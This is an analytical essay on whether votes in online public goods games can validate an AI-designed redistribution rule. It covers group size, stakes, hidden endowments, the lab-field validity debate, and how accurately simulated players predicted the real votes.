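Only the drop to 11.0 was statistically significant. A group of 20 is unlikely to discourage people more than a group of 40, so chance probably explains part of the pattern. These players also decided before learning anything about one another, and the problem with a small return may become clear only with experience.

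In *Public good provision by large groups*, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019) let people gain that experience. They linked four German laboratories so that up to 100 students could play ten rounds together, with €1.20 each per round. They were testing the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 claim that large groups will fail to provide a shared good when each member's contribution makes no noticeable difference.

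Weimann and colleagues reject that claim, because even groups of 100 with a return of 0.02 gave something. In their strongest comparison, groups of eight with a return of 0.25 gave 27 percent of their money, and groups of 100 with a return of 0.04 gave 23 percent. But the multiplier was 2 for the smaller groups and 4 for the larger ones. The published averages look less encouraging when sorted by multiplier.

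| Multiplier | Players | Average given |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 20, 30 or 60 | 12%, 10%, 11% |
| 1.6 | 40 | 16% |
| 2 | 8 | 27% |
| 2 | 100 | 13% |
| 2.4 | 40 or 60 | 19%, 20% |
| 3.6 | 30 or 60 | 26%, 26% |

With a multiplier of 2, players in groups of 100 gave half as much as players in groups of eight. But among groups of 20 or more with the same multiplier, size made little difference, so growing from a handful of people to a few dozen seems to matter more than growing further. *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games* (Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues, 2019) also found indistinguishable average contributions when it compared groups of about 100 and about 1,000 players, both with a multiplier of 10. However, the study ran only one group of 1,000, and its multiplier was far more generous than DeepMind's 1.6.

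Weimann and colleagues expect group size to keep affecting how much people give. They think people give when the benefit of cooperating is obvious, and they measure how obvious it is by how far each player's return per unit given exceeds 1 divided by the number of players. Above that threshold, giving benefits the group. With a multiplier of 1.6, the gap is 0.15 for four players, 0.015 for 40 and 0.0006 for 1,000. Their best-fitting equation predicts average giving of about 9 percent among 1,000 players, but that is ten times larger than any group they tested.

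### What size would do to the vote

The return falls as the group grows because all these experiments divided the fund equally. The libertarian rule gives back 1.6 coins for each coin contributed in a group of any size. The liberal egalitarian rule, which pays players according to the share of their endowment they contribute, is also unaffected by group size. If one player in four has 10 coins, the rest have 4 and everyone contributes everything, it pays each person 8.8 coins whether there are four players or 4,000. The HCRM works in much the same way, so it would probably beat equal sharing by more in a large group than among four players.

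A larger group would weaken the head player's protection, however. In a group of four with these endowments, each tail player loses 2.4 coins if the head player stops contributing under the liberal egalitarian rule. In a group of 1,000 with the same proportions, each of the other players loses less than a hundredth of a coin if one head player stops. The majority would notice only if many head players withdrew, so it might vote for a harsher rule than the four-player groups preferred.

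Each vote would also matter less. Under DeepMind's lottery, one vote among 1,000 would move the odds by 0.1 percentage points instead of 25. Voters would then lose almost nothing by voting on principle, as in a national election, so they might vote less selfishly than the players in the experiment did.

We don't know what the HCRM would do with 1,000 players. The network applies the same calculations to every player and every pair of players, so nothing in its structure limits it to four. But it adds up signals from all the players, and with 1,000 players those sums would be far outside the range it was trained on.

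### Larger stakes

Most players in these experiments had very little money at stake. Wu and colleagues paid in chances to win $2, which made a full endowment worth 2 cents on average. The German students left with about €15 each, and DeepMind's players earned at most £8.

Larger sums quickly become unaffordable in large studies. Isaac and colleagues spent over $900 on each of their 40-person cash games. Paying £2,000 to each of the 4,776 people in DeepMind's first three experiments would have cost about £9.6 million.

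Raising the stakes seems to affect some choices more than others. In a 2008 public goods experiment, Martin Kocher and colleagues found that higher stakes did not significantly change contributions or punishment. In a 2011 experiment in north-east India, Steffen Andersen and colleagues raised the sum in an ultimatum game from 20 rupees to 20,000. Responders became much less willing to reject low offers, presumably because rejecting one now meant giving up a large sum.

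A vote is more like the responder's choice than a contribution, since a player may have to choose between a fairer rule and a more profitable one. DeepMind's players already voted mostly for their own benefit with pennies at stake. If larger sums mean that players give up more money by choosing the fairer rule, votes would follow payouts even more closely, and any preference for penalising free riders would matter less.

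### Longer games

DeepMind's players spent less than ten minutes under each referee. Isaac and colleagues ran much longer games under equal sharing, with groups of ten and a return of 0.30. Giving fell from 57.5 percent of tokens to 6.8 percent in two 40-round games, and from 51 percent to 19 percent in one 60-round game. Giving declined more slowly in games with more rounds, even though these players had taken part in shorter games before.

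Ten-round games may therefore exaggerate how fast cooperation collapses under equal sharing, the rule that the HCRM beat most easily. Equal sharing would have a better chance over the first ten rounds of a longer game, but cooperation might collapse anyway, because contributions still fell a long way.

Pereda and colleagues spread their game over two weeks, with one decision a day. Players gave about 47 percent of their points on the first day and slightly more over the next few days. Giving then declined, but more slowly than in typical laboratory games. The players knew only that the game would end within 20 days, so they could not plan for a final round. By the fourteenth day, 18 percent of recruits had dropped out, most of them without making a single decision. Long online games are therefore feasible, and DeepMind's vote could be repeated with players who had spent two weeks under each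 rule instead of ten minutes.

More rounds alone would not make the game resemble an economy, because players receive the same endowment each time and can't invest what they have earned. Suppose that each round's earnings became the next round's endowment and that everyone contributed everything. Under the libertarian rule, 10 coins would grow to about 1,100 in ten rounds and 4 coins to about 440. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, head and tail players would all have 8.8 coins after one round and stay equal from then on.

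In the actual game, the head player starts every round rich again, however much the referee took in the last one. Players could see how each rule affected their income but not how it would affect their wealth. A head player who stood to lose a fortune permanently might resist much harder, and a tail player who expected to catch up might no longer want redistribution.

### Hidden endowments

DeepMind's network could pay people by the share they gave because it had a list of everyone's endowments. A government has no such list.

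Optimal tax theory, which the economist James Mirrlees gave its modern form in 1971, starts from this problem. In his model, the government can observe what people earn but not what they are able to earn. Suppose a surgeon who works one day a week and a care worker who works six both earn £30,000. The surgeon is using a small part of a large endowment and the care worker nearly all of a small one, so a rule that paid by share of endowment would treat them very differently, but the tax office sees only that their incomes are the same.

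If the government taxes high earners to support low earners, a surgeon can work less and collect support meant for a care worker. The tax system therefore has to leave able people better off when they earn more than when they pass as less able, which limits how much it can redistribute. The limit depends on how sharply people cut back their work when taxed. Tacchetti and colleagues report that estimates of the best tax rates range from about 20 to 80 percent, depending on what economists assume about this response.

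Hiding coins in the DeepMind game would be even easier than hiding ability. Suppose the head player has 10 coins, the tail players have 4 each and contribute all of them, and the liberal egalitarian referee has to rely on the head player to declare how many coins they have.

| Head player declares | Head player gives | Head player ends with | Each tail player ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (true) | 10 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
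| 10 (true) | 4 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| 10 (true) | 0 | 10.0 | 6.4 |
| 4 (false) | 4 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| 1 (false) | 1 | 14.2 | 5.2 |

A head player who declares a single coin and gives it appears to have given everything, and receives as much from the fund as a tail player who really did give everything. Tail players have the same incentive to under-declare. If everyone declares and gives one coin, everyone appears to have given 100 percent, so the HCRM's penalty for giving less than half would not apply to anyone. A rule that pays by share of endowment would then divide the fund equally, and the fund would hold 6.4 coins instead of 35.2.

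The libertarian and strict egalitarian rules ignore endowments, so players would gain nothing by lying about them. Private endowments are therefore most damaging to the HCRM and its closest rival, the two rules that did best in the votes.

Audits could help deter lying. In the table, lying earns the head player 4.2 coins more than the best honest choice. If the referee caught one false declaration in ten, the fine would have to exceed 42 coins to remove the incentive to lie, which is more than four times the head player's endowment. Governments face less evasion when someone other than the taxpayer reports the income. In a Danish experiment with about 40,000 taxpayers, published in 2011, Henrik Kleven and colleagues found very little evasion of income that employers and banks had reported to the tax authority, but a good deal of evasion of income that people reported themselves.

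Third-party reports show what people earned but not what they could have earned, and people can still legally move or relabel income. A business owner may be able to take dividends instead of a salary, or delay a payment until a year with lower taxes. Tacchetti and colleagues note that even the simulated workers in the AI Economist learned to shift income between tax years.

A version of the DeepMind game could test this by letting players declare their own endowments and training the AI on those declarations. The AI might learn a rule that relies less on endowments and redistributes less. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The problem did not arise in the common-pool study because the AI manager handed out the units itself and did not need players to report what they had.

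Players also receive information from the institution. Four people can easily follow what each of them gives, but a thousand need a summary. When Pereda and colleagues told groups of about 100 how many people had given each amount, without stating the average, players split into those who gave everything and those who gave nothing. Players who saw only the average mostly gave amounts near the middle. Anyone running a rule for a large population would have to choose a summary, and that choice could change how people behave under the rule.

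### Parties, representatives, exit and courts

Players in the DeepMind game chose between two referees that researchers had selected. Nobody campaigned, stood for office, left for another group or appealed. Experimenters have added something like each of these options to other games, but apparently never to a vote on an AI-designed redistribution rule.

The closest thing to party competition is a 2013 experiment by Jens Großer and Ernesto Reuben. Participants earned unequal incomes by trading, then voted for one of two candidates, who each proposed how much to redistribute. The winning policies redistributed almost all income, and trading became less efficient. Unlike parties, the candidates had no members or long-standing reputations to protect.

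In a 2011 study of representation, John Hamman, Roberto Weber and Jonathan Woon had groups elect one member to decide what everybody would contribute. Groups tended to elect generous people, and contributions rose. An AI-designed rule might also have to compete with elected representatives, since people may prefer a person they can replace to a formula, even one that pays them more.

The experiment by Gürerk and colleagues is a clearer precedent for exit, because its players could move between a group with sanctions and one without. A player who left the DeepMind game gave up the vote and the remaining earnings. If head players could take their 10 coins to a group with a libertarian referee, many probably would, because the libertarian rule turns those coins into 16. The tail players left behind would have less to share and might vote for a milder rule to keep the remaining head players.

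Courts are the hardest of the four to reproduce. Thomas Markussen, Louis Putterman and Jean-Robert Tyran came close in 2016 with a central authority that sometimes made mistakes. Cooperation fell about as much when the authority failed to punish free riders as when it punished people who had contributed. The HCRM never made such mistakes, because it always had the correct figures. A tax authority working from false or incomplete reports would make both kinds of mistake, and people would need some way to challenge its decisions.

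## Whether choices in games predict conduct outside them

People who are generous in a coin game may be no more generous than others when they deal with their neighbours or the tax office. Economists have argued for two decades about whether choices in games predict behaviour outside them. They have also checked how often a laboratory result holds up when another laboratory repeats the experiment.

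### Repeating an experiment

Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, repeated 18 experiments that two leading journals had published between 2011 and 2014. They recruited enough people to have at least a 90 percent chance of detecting each effect if the original estimate was right. Eleven experiments (61 percent) again produced a significant effect in the same direction. On average, the new effects were 66 percent as large as the originals. In a similar psychology project, only 36 percent of the results had reappeared.

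Seven of the eight studies with an original p-value below 0.01 replicated, compared with four of the other ten. This suggests that the HCRM result is more likely to replicate than the HCMD-zero result. The HCRM beat all three human-written rules, with p-values below 0.001, while HCMD-zero's lead over the liberal egalitarian rule narrowly missed significance. No outside team appears to have published a replication of either vote.

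An exact repeat of an experiment shows only that one design gives a stable result. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked 45 research teams to each design an online experiment to test whether competition affects how morally people behave. Each team chose its own form of competition and measure of morality, such as cheating or giving to charity. The organisers randomly assigned 18,123 people on Prolific to the designs, so differences between participants could not explain differences between results.

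On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.09 standard deviations. But the true effect varied between designs with a standard deviation of 0.17, about twice the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in around 30 percent of designs, however many people took part. The teams' ratings of the quality of one another's designs explained almost none of the variation.

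List (2026), in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, discusses a broader comparison by Felix Holzmeister and colleagues (2024), which drew on 86 studies of why estimates of the same effect differ. Estimates varied more with the design of the experiment and the choice of statistical analysis than with who took part, and allowing for these sources of variation roughly doubled the margin of error.

Nobody knows whether doubling the margin of error would be right for DeepMind's game, but it shows how the results could change. If votes are treated as independent, the HCRM's 54.5 percent vote share against the liberal egalitarian rule has a 95 percent confidence interval from 52.2 to 56.9 percent. Doubling the margin of error widens the interval to between 49.8 and 59.2 percent, which includes a tie. The interval for the HCRM's vote share against the libertarian rule would still exclude a tie after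 the same adjustment.

### Money, morals and being watched

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, use a simple model to explain why people might be more generous in a game than elsewhere. A person choosing an action *a* cares about a moral payoff, *M*, and a money payoff, *W*:

*U*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) = *M*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + *W*(*a*, *v*)

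Here *v* is the amount of money at stake, *n* is the strength of the social norm against acting selfishly, and *s* is how closely other people are watching. Norms and scrutiny affect only the moral payoff, while the stakes affect both.

Suppose a player has 10 coins in the usual four-player game with equal sharing. Each coin given returns 0.4 coins to the giver, so it costs 0.6. Let the moral value of giving the first coin be *k*, measured in coins, and let the value of each further coin fall steadily until it reaches zero at the tenth. The player keeps giving until the moral value of another coin no longer exceeds its cost:

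*k* × (1 − coins given ÷ 10) = 0.6

| Moral value of the first coin (*k*) | Coins given |
|---|---|
| 0.6 or less | 0 |
| 0.75 | 2 |
| 1.0 | 4 |
| 1.2 | 5 |

If being watched raises *k* from 0.75 to 1.2, the same player gives 5 coins instead of 2, although the payoffs have not changed. Higher stakes can have the opposite effect. If each coin were worth 50 percent more and *k* stayed at 1.2, giving one would cost the equivalent of 0.9, and the player would give only 2.5 coins.

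Levitt and List combine this model with three observations about laboratories to predict that games overstate generosity. Participants know that an experimenter is recording what they do, the stakes are usually low, and volunteers may be unusually helpful. The model predicts that games understate generosity in settings where these conditions are reversed. For example, Levitt and List accept that people who choose to join the clergy may be more generous than laboratory volunteers.

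In several experiments, people gave more when they felt watched. In the 1990s, Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues gave people $10 to divide with a stranger. Under normal conditions, 46 percent gave at least $3, but only 16 percent did when the experimenter could not tell who had given what. Other researchers' results cast doubt on this finding. In a later experiment, a picture of two eyes on the computer screen raised the share of people who gave anything from 55 to 88 percent. DeepMind's players never met an experimenter, so they probably felt less watched than students in a laboratory, though they knew someone was recording their choices.

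Comparisons with real giving also suggest that games overstate generosity. Matthias Benz and Stephan Meier studied students at the University of Zurich, who are regularly asked to donate to two social funds. Al-Ubaydli and List report that students who had never donated gave 75 percent of their experimental money to the same funds in the laboratory. Yet students who gave more in the laboratory also tended to give more in real life. A game can therefore exaggerate how generous people are and still give some indication of who is more generous.

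Whether people are as generous outside the laboratory as in it depends on the situation. In 2013, Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer described an experiment in which people at bus stops in Las Vegas received casino chips and a chance to share them with a stranger. People who knew it was an experiment gave substantial amounts, but those who didn't know gave nothing. In a Dutch experiment that Jan Stoop reported a year later, people who could keep money or pass it on were just as generous at home as in a laboratory, and just as generous when they didn't know they were being studied.

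### Lost wallets

Higher stakes do not always make people more selfish. In 2019, Alain Cohn and colleagues published an experiment with more than 17,000 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. A research assistant handed each wallet to someone at the counter of a bank, hotel, museum or other public place, claimed to have found it in the street, and left. Each wallet contained its owner's email address. Some had no money, while others had the local equivalent of about $13.

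On average, 40 percent of people emailed the owner of a wallet without money, and 51 percent did so when there was money inside. In the UK, the US and Poland, where the researchers also tried wallets with about $94, the rate rose from 46 percent without money to 61 percent with the smaller sum and 72 percent with the larger one. The researchers asked economists and members of the public to predict the results, and neither group expected the rate to rise with the amount of money.

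Levitt and List's model can accommodate the finding because it allows the moral cost of breaking a norm to rise with the stakes, *v*. They observe that people forgive shoplifting more readily than embezzling millions. But this flexibility also makes the model harder to refute. When a higher *v* increases both the temptation and the guilt, the model can't predict which effect will be larger unless both have been measured.

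Even a count of returned wallets depends on what researchers treat as honesty. In the original experiment, Chinese participants were among the least likely to email the wallet's owner. Qian Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment in China in 2023 and also checked whether people had kept the wallet safe for its owner to collect. A similar share of people emailed the owner, but many more kept the wallet safe than emailed. When choices in a game do not match conduct outside it, the reason may therefore be a poor measure of that conduct.

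### The sports-card traders

The best-known evidence for Levitt and List's position comes from an experiment List ran with sports-card dealers in the early 2000s. It used a gift exchange game, in which a buyer offers a price and the seller then chooses how good a product to supply. Better products cost the seller more, and the seller does not have to reward a generous price.

In a laboratory version with abstract goods, dealers supplied better quality to buyers who offered more, as students usually do. They did the same in the laboratory with real baseball cards. List then sent buyers to the dealers' stalls at a card show, where the dealers did not know they were in an experiment. Price had little relationship to quality when dealers thought the buyer could not have the card checked or was unlikely to come back. The relationship was strong only when a dealer had a reputation to protect. List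 concluded that reputation works best when someone can also verify quality.

Colin Camerer, who also led the replication project, wrote a critical reply to Levitt and List in 2011. He argued that nothing about laboratories inevitably prevents their results from carrying over to other settings. Researchers can change any feature of an experiment, except observation by an experimenter, to match a particular setting more closely.

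Camerer also reanalysed List's data. According to Al-Ubaydli and List, he concentrated on the data for which laboratory and field conditions matched most closely. When he used different statistical tests, some of the differences went from significant to marginal. He also pointed out that dealers rewarded generous prices more under some conditions at the card show than in the laboratory.

Al-Ubaydli and List reply that List's explanation predicts this last result, since dealers with reputations at stake should reward good customers. They object that Camerer discarded hundreds of observations and used tests that economists rarely use. They also got different results when they tried to reproduce two of his three tests, though the differences barely affected his argument. Camerer also left out the period before anyone had announced a card-grading service, when neither local nor visiting dealers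 rewarded higher prices.

Both sides agree that dealers supplied lower quality at the show than in the laboratory for the same prices. They disagree about whether dealers' goodwill towards buyers disappeared or only shrank. A marginal result in a small part of the data cannot settle that, since it shows neither that the laboratory and the show were alike nor that they differed.

Al-Ubaydli and List have stronger evidence on who volunteers for experiments. Robert Slonim and colleagues ran short experiments with 892 economics students during class, then invited them to a laboratory session. The students who came had lower incomes and more free time than those who didn't, and did voluntary work more often. Using a full statistical model, Slonim and colleagues estimated that some of these types of students would be overrepresented by more than two to one.

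### Is the field more real?

Falk and Heckman (2009), in *Lab Experiments Are a Major Source of Knowledge in the Social Sciences*, reject the idea that field results are automatically more informative than laboratory results. If the size of an effect depends on its surroundings, a laboratory experiment and a field study at a card show each measure it under only one set of conditions.

In their terms, students in a laboratory, dealers at a card show and the situation a policymaker cares about are three different sets of conditions. The policymaker's situation is not necessarily more like the card show than the laboratory. For example, a dealer haggling with a stranger faces competitive pressure that members of a housing cooperative sharing a repair bill do not. Anyone who wants to apply either result needs to explain which differences matter.

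Falk and Heckman also question whether low stakes explain the generosity seen in experiments. In one gift exchange experiment, participants played for the equivalent of three months' income and still rewarded generous offers. They add that outside the laboratory, too, many decisions involve small sums and people are often observed.

The two camps disagree less than their exchanges suggest. List's 2026 paper defends laboratory experiments against economists who would abandon them. He argues that researchers should stop treating laboratory and field experiments as rival measures of the same quantity, because they estimate different ones. His example is a laboratory study that measures how much more people give when giving becomes cheaper. The estimate is informative, but it may not be the one a city needs when planning a tax break on donations.

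### Seven games and five requests

Much of this argument concerns average behaviour, which is a separate matter from whether the people who are generous in games are also generous elsewhere. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) report the most systematic test of this second question in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*. They recruited 363 people in London, mostly current and former students, for three sessions in the same week.

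In the first session, participants reported how often they had done 20 kinds of good deed, such as giving money to charity. In the second, they played seven games, including a four-player public goods game with £10 each and an MPCR of 0.5. In the third, they did an unrelated task and received £30, partly in coins. As each participant left, a research assistant made one of five requests. Participants did not know that their response was part of the experiment.

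| Request | People with usable data | Helped or gave money |
|---|---|---|
| Carry two boxes downstairs | 50 | 88% |
| Lend a phone for a call | 44 | 70% |
| Give to a children's charity | 59 | 58% |
| Give to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% |
| Give to the laboratory's research fund | 48 | 50% |

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez compared eight decisions from the games with the five responses and with a combined measure of the three requests for money. Only one of the 48 correlations was statistically significant, fewer than the two or three that chance alone would produce. That correlation was between the amount people entrusted to a partner in one game and their donations to the children's charity, and they think it was probably a coincidence.

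Two-thirds of the correlations between game decisions were significant, and some were above 0.4. Three of the eight decisions, including contributions to the public good, also correlated significantly with the good deeds people reported, but none of these correlations was above 0.2.

The groups were too small to rule out a weak relationship for any single request. With 59 people, a true correlation of 0.14 would be statistically significant less than a fifth of the time. Only six people refused to carry the boxes, which left very little variation to predict. But small samples are a less convincing explanation for the 48 results taken together. If every true correlation had been 0.14, then by a rough calculation eight or nine should have been significant.

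The published version, *On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019), adds a meta-analysis of earlier research. Only 39.7 percent of the reported correlations between games and field behaviour were significant, and the average correlation was 0.14. At that size, choices in a game explain about 2 percent of the variation in behaviour outside it. The true average may be lower, because researchers are more likely to publish a correlation than the lack of one.

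### Forests and fisheries

Some studies that did find a link involved people managing a real common resource. In 2010, Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld reported on 49 groups that jointly managed forests in the Bale region of Ethiopia. They had 679 group members play a two-person public goods game in which each player stated how much they would give for every amount the other might give. About a third were conditional cooperators, but the share ranged from none in some groups to 88 percent in another.

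Groups with more conditional cooperators had healthier forests, judged by the number of young trees. Conditional cooperators also spent more time patrolling for people who took wood illegally, which may help explain the difference. One survey can't rule out that the influence also runs the other way, since living in a well-run group may teach people to expect cooperation and return it.

In 2011, Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt published a similar comparison for people who caught fish and shrimp in a lake in north-eastern Brazil. Nets and shrimp traps with larger openings let young animals escape and breed, which leaves more for everyone later but reduces the owner's catch now. People who had given more in a public goods game used nets and traps with larger openings, as did people who had shown more patience in a separate experiment on choosing between money now and money later. As one would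 expect, patience did not predict giving in the public goods game, because that game had no future catch to protect.

These studies are persuasive partly because the game and the field behaviour had the same structure. But a shared structure doesn't guarantee that choices in the game will predict behaviour outside it. In Sierra Leone, Maarten Voors and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between villagers' choices in a public goods game and what they gave to a real community project. Of 26 earlier studies that Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez classified, seven found a correlation, five found none, and 14 had mixed results.

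An experiment with Dutch anglers helps explain why the results vary. Jan Stoop, Charles Noussair and Daan van Soest (2012) let groups at a fishing pond earn money for one another by catching fewer fish. The incentives matched those of a public goods game, yet the anglers barely cooperated. When they played a standard version with money, they cooperated about as much as people usually do, even at the pond. So neither the anglers nor the location explained the difference, which appeared when cooperating meant fishing less.

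That finding matters for the votes DeepMind collected, because choosing between two referees who divide coins may have the same structure as choosing a tax system but feel like a different kind of decision.

### How noise hides a relationship

A low correlation can also come from poor measurement. Someone's choice in a single game depends partly on a lasting disposition and partly on things like mood or a misread instruction. Whether the same person gives to a charity collector may depend on being late for a train. Such chance influences make the observed correlation smaller than the true one:

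observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the game × reliability of the field measure)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that comes from lasting differences between people. Suppose the true correlation between cooperativeness in games and in daily life is 0.5, and the reliability is 0.4 for one game choice and 0.2 for one field observation. The observed correlation would then be 0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.2), or about 0.14, the same as the average in the meta-analysis.

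Averaging several measurements of each kind cancels out some of the chance influences. With the same invented reliabilities, the results would be as follows.

| Game choices averaged | Field observations averaged | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 14 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 14 | 0.40 |

An observed correlation of 0.14 could mean that the true relationship is weak, or that noisy measurements obscure a stronger one. Researchers can tell which only by measuring repeatedly. In a 2023 study by Xinghua Wang and Daniel Navarro-Martinez, people played three games on seven occasions and reported their helpful acts every day for two weeks. A single game predicted a single act poorly, but the correlation rose substantially as the researchers averaged over more games and more acts. However, the daily acts were self-reported, and people who like to appear generous may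 both exaggerate in a diary and give more in a game.

This may be one reason the Ethiopian study found a link. It compared whole groups, with about 14 players in each, so many of the chance influences on individual choices would have cancelled out.

In another set of experiments, published in 2023, Wang and Navarro-Martinez had the same people play several versions of a dictator game and later presented them with real requests for help or money. Each version borrowed more details from the real situations. Choices in the game correlated much more strongly with responses to the requests as the game became more like them.

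The two remedies suggest different explanations for the low correlations. If averaging is enough, people have a general tendency to cooperate that a single game measures badly. If context is needed, generosity depends heavily on the situation, and a game without any context captures little of it. Both explanations seem partly true, but the second is a bigger problem for DeepMind's method, because collecting more votes in the same coin game reduces noise without adding the missing context.

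### What a public goods game should predict

Researchers have compared choices in games with conduct as varied as catching shrimp, drinking beer and registering library books. Whether or not a correlation appears, the result is easy to explain afterwards, either by finding a reason why the game should have predicted the behaviour or by saying that it was never meant to.

Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, tried to establish what specialists expect. They reviewed 52 papers from leading economics journals and used a language model to analyse 433 more from other journals. They also surveyed 89 people from the mailing list of the Economic Science Association, the main organisation for experimental economists.

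Their combined ranking for public goods games put behaviour in groups and teams first, followed by social and household life, environmental policy, and taxation. About 12 percent of the situations that survey respondents suggested for these games concerned tax. In the larger review, taxation came up in only 6 percent of the published public goods papers that mentioned any setting outside the laboratory.

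This ranking records what experts expect, so it can't show that the games predict any of these things. Researchers can still use it to commit to a test before seeing the data. None of the five requests in the London study concerned teamwork, household life or tax, though giving to an environmental charity was close to the third item. The null result is therefore weaker evidence against public goods games than a null result on how people share work with colleagues would have been.

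"Taxation" also covers different kinds of conduct. A game might predict who pays tax honestly without predicting who would vote for a more redistributive schedule. DeepMind's claim depends mainly on voting, but the lab-field studies described here mostly compared behavior in games with giving, helping or restraint outside them.

### Predicting a person and predicting the effect of a rule

A game can fail to predict what individuals do and still predict how a group responds to a new rule. For example, four people might each have 10 coins to share, first under an old rule and then under a new one, both in a game and in their neighbourhood.

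| | Game, old rule | Game, new rule | Neighbourhood, old rule | Neighbourhood, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Ben | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Cara | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Dev | 8 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| **Average** | **5** | **7** | **5** | **7** |

The correlation between what these people give in the game and in the neighbourhood is zero, yet the new rule raises average giving by 2 coins in both. Conversely, the most generous players might also be the most honest taxpayers, but a rule that raised giving in the game could still lower tax revenue if it led everyone to hide more income.

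Evidence on the effects of treatments and rules is more encouraging than evidence on individuals. Coppock and Green (2015) reviewed parallel laboratory and field experiments and found that treatments with larger effects in one setting tended to have larger effects in the other (rank correlation 0.73). They caution that researchers choose which studies to pair ad hoc, and that selective publication may inflate the agreement. The correlation is not directly comparable with the 0.14 for individuals, but average effects across many people should be easier to predict than single choices.

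In a field experiment by Erez Yoeli and colleagues (2013), a power company wanted households to contribute to a public good by joining a scheme to prevent blackouts. Letting neighbours see who had signed up tripled participation, and this effect was more than four times that of a $25 payment. Laboratory experiments on anonymity had correctly predicted the direction of the effect, although they may exaggerate how much people give, partly because participants are being watched.

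Predicting votes from the game requires a further condition, that wealth and willingness to share are related in the same way outside the game as in it. In the table, the same four levels of giving appear in the game and in the neighbourhood, so a rule that rewards giving would have as many winners in both, though not the same ones. But DeepMind chose its head players at random, so rich players were, on average, as inclined to share as poor ones. Outside the game, richer people may be more or less willing to share than poorer people. If they tend to give a smaller fraction of what they have, a rule like the HCRM would take more from them than it did in the game, and both support among the poor and resistance among the rich could grow.

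## Predicting behaviour under rules nobody has lived with

The AI that designed the HCRM learned from about ten million simulated games in which virtual players made every choice. Half the games used the AI's own trial rules, and half used the liberal egalitarian rule. A designer can't easily avoid relying on such simulations, because the aim is to find a rule that nobody has tried, and there are no records of how people behave under such a rule.

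### How well the virtual players predicted the votes

Each virtual player in the 2022 study was a recurrent neural network, which stored information from earlier rounds, so its contributions could depend on a run of poor payouts as well as the latest one. In the simulated games, each player's predicted contributions depended on those of the others, so an error in round 2 could grow by round 10. Koster and colleagues also point out that the AI's trial rules could produce payouts unlike any in the human data.

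A virtual player's vote depended only on how much more one rule had paid it than the other, relative to its endowment. The researchers set the slope of the voting formula at 1.4, but other slopes led the AI to similar rules.

The supplement to the preprint gives the HCRM's share of the vote among virtual players, which the table compares with the real results.

| Endowments | Strict egalitarian: virtual | Real | Libertarian: virtual | Real | Liberal egalitarian: virtual | Real |
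|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 60.5% | 56.8% | 60.6% | 62.2% | 51.3% | 43.5% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 61.7% | 70.3% | 54.6% | 66.7% | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 64.4% | 62.8% | 53.0% | 58.3% | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 64.2% | 68.8% | 52.3% | 57.5% | 51.5% | 51.1% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 67.5% | 70.7% | 52.1% | 59.8% | 51.9% | 64.5% |

The virtual players predicted the right winner in 14 of the 15 contests, but guessing that the HCRM always wins would have done equally well. Their predicted vote shares were off by about 5.5 percentage points on average. Some of that error is chance, because most of the contests against the first two rules had only about 150 votes. Chance explains the errors in the last column poorly. The virtual players predicted a near tie every time there, and they missed by 8 and 13 points in the top and bottom rows. Those rows had 372 votes each, so sampling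 error would rarely exceed 5 points if the votes were independent.

The voting formula shows how large the second miss was. If all four players gained equally from the HCRM, a 51.9 percent vote would mean that each earned about half a coin more over ten rounds than under the liberal egalitarian rule. A 64.5 percent vote would require a gain of more than four coins each.

Errors of this size also cast doubt on the choice of training opponent. The liberal egalitarian rule won the simulated tournament, but it beat a rule halfway between itself and the libertarian one by only 50.6 percent to 49.4. Real players might well have preferred the halfway rule, which was not an option in any of the published votes.

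### Simulated players who know the rule

Koster and colleagues also trained a rule with "rational" players in place of the virtual players that imitated people's contributions. The rational players used the exact redistribution rule to calculate their contributions. A typical one started by contributing half its endowment. After each round, it changed its contribution in whichever direction would raise its own earnings if the others kept theirs the same. The rational players voted by the same formula as the virtual players.

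The rational mechanism lost to the HCRM overall. The HCRM won 59.5 percent of the vote in unequal groups, but when everyone had 10 coins it won 47.9 percent, which is not reliably different from a tie.

The AI didn't predict that real head players would stop contributing, perhaps because the simulated players were modelled as having perfect knowledge of the rule. If a rule returns 1.01 coins for each extra coin contributed, a rational head player will give more, so the AI can pass nearly all the gains to the tail players. A real person would have to notice a gain of a hundredth of a coin while the other players' contributions were also changing, and might resent the arrangement even then.

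A designer may not always need human data. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that the rule from *The Good Shepherd*, which also came from simulated players alone, raised contributions among real people. The AI there was maximising total earnings, so it had less reason to take from the head player to win the other three players' votes.

### A closer fit in the common-pool game

In the common-pool study, Koster and colleagues report that their virtual players behaved "almost exactly like real human players". They compared simulated and real games on total takings, inequality, the number of players still receiving offers and how long the pool lasted, and the plots overlap closely for all four rules in the first experiment. The simulations also predicted how people would do under the one-line formula, although no game in the virtual players' training data had used it. The researchers conclude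 that such a model could in theory evaluate "any new mechanism".

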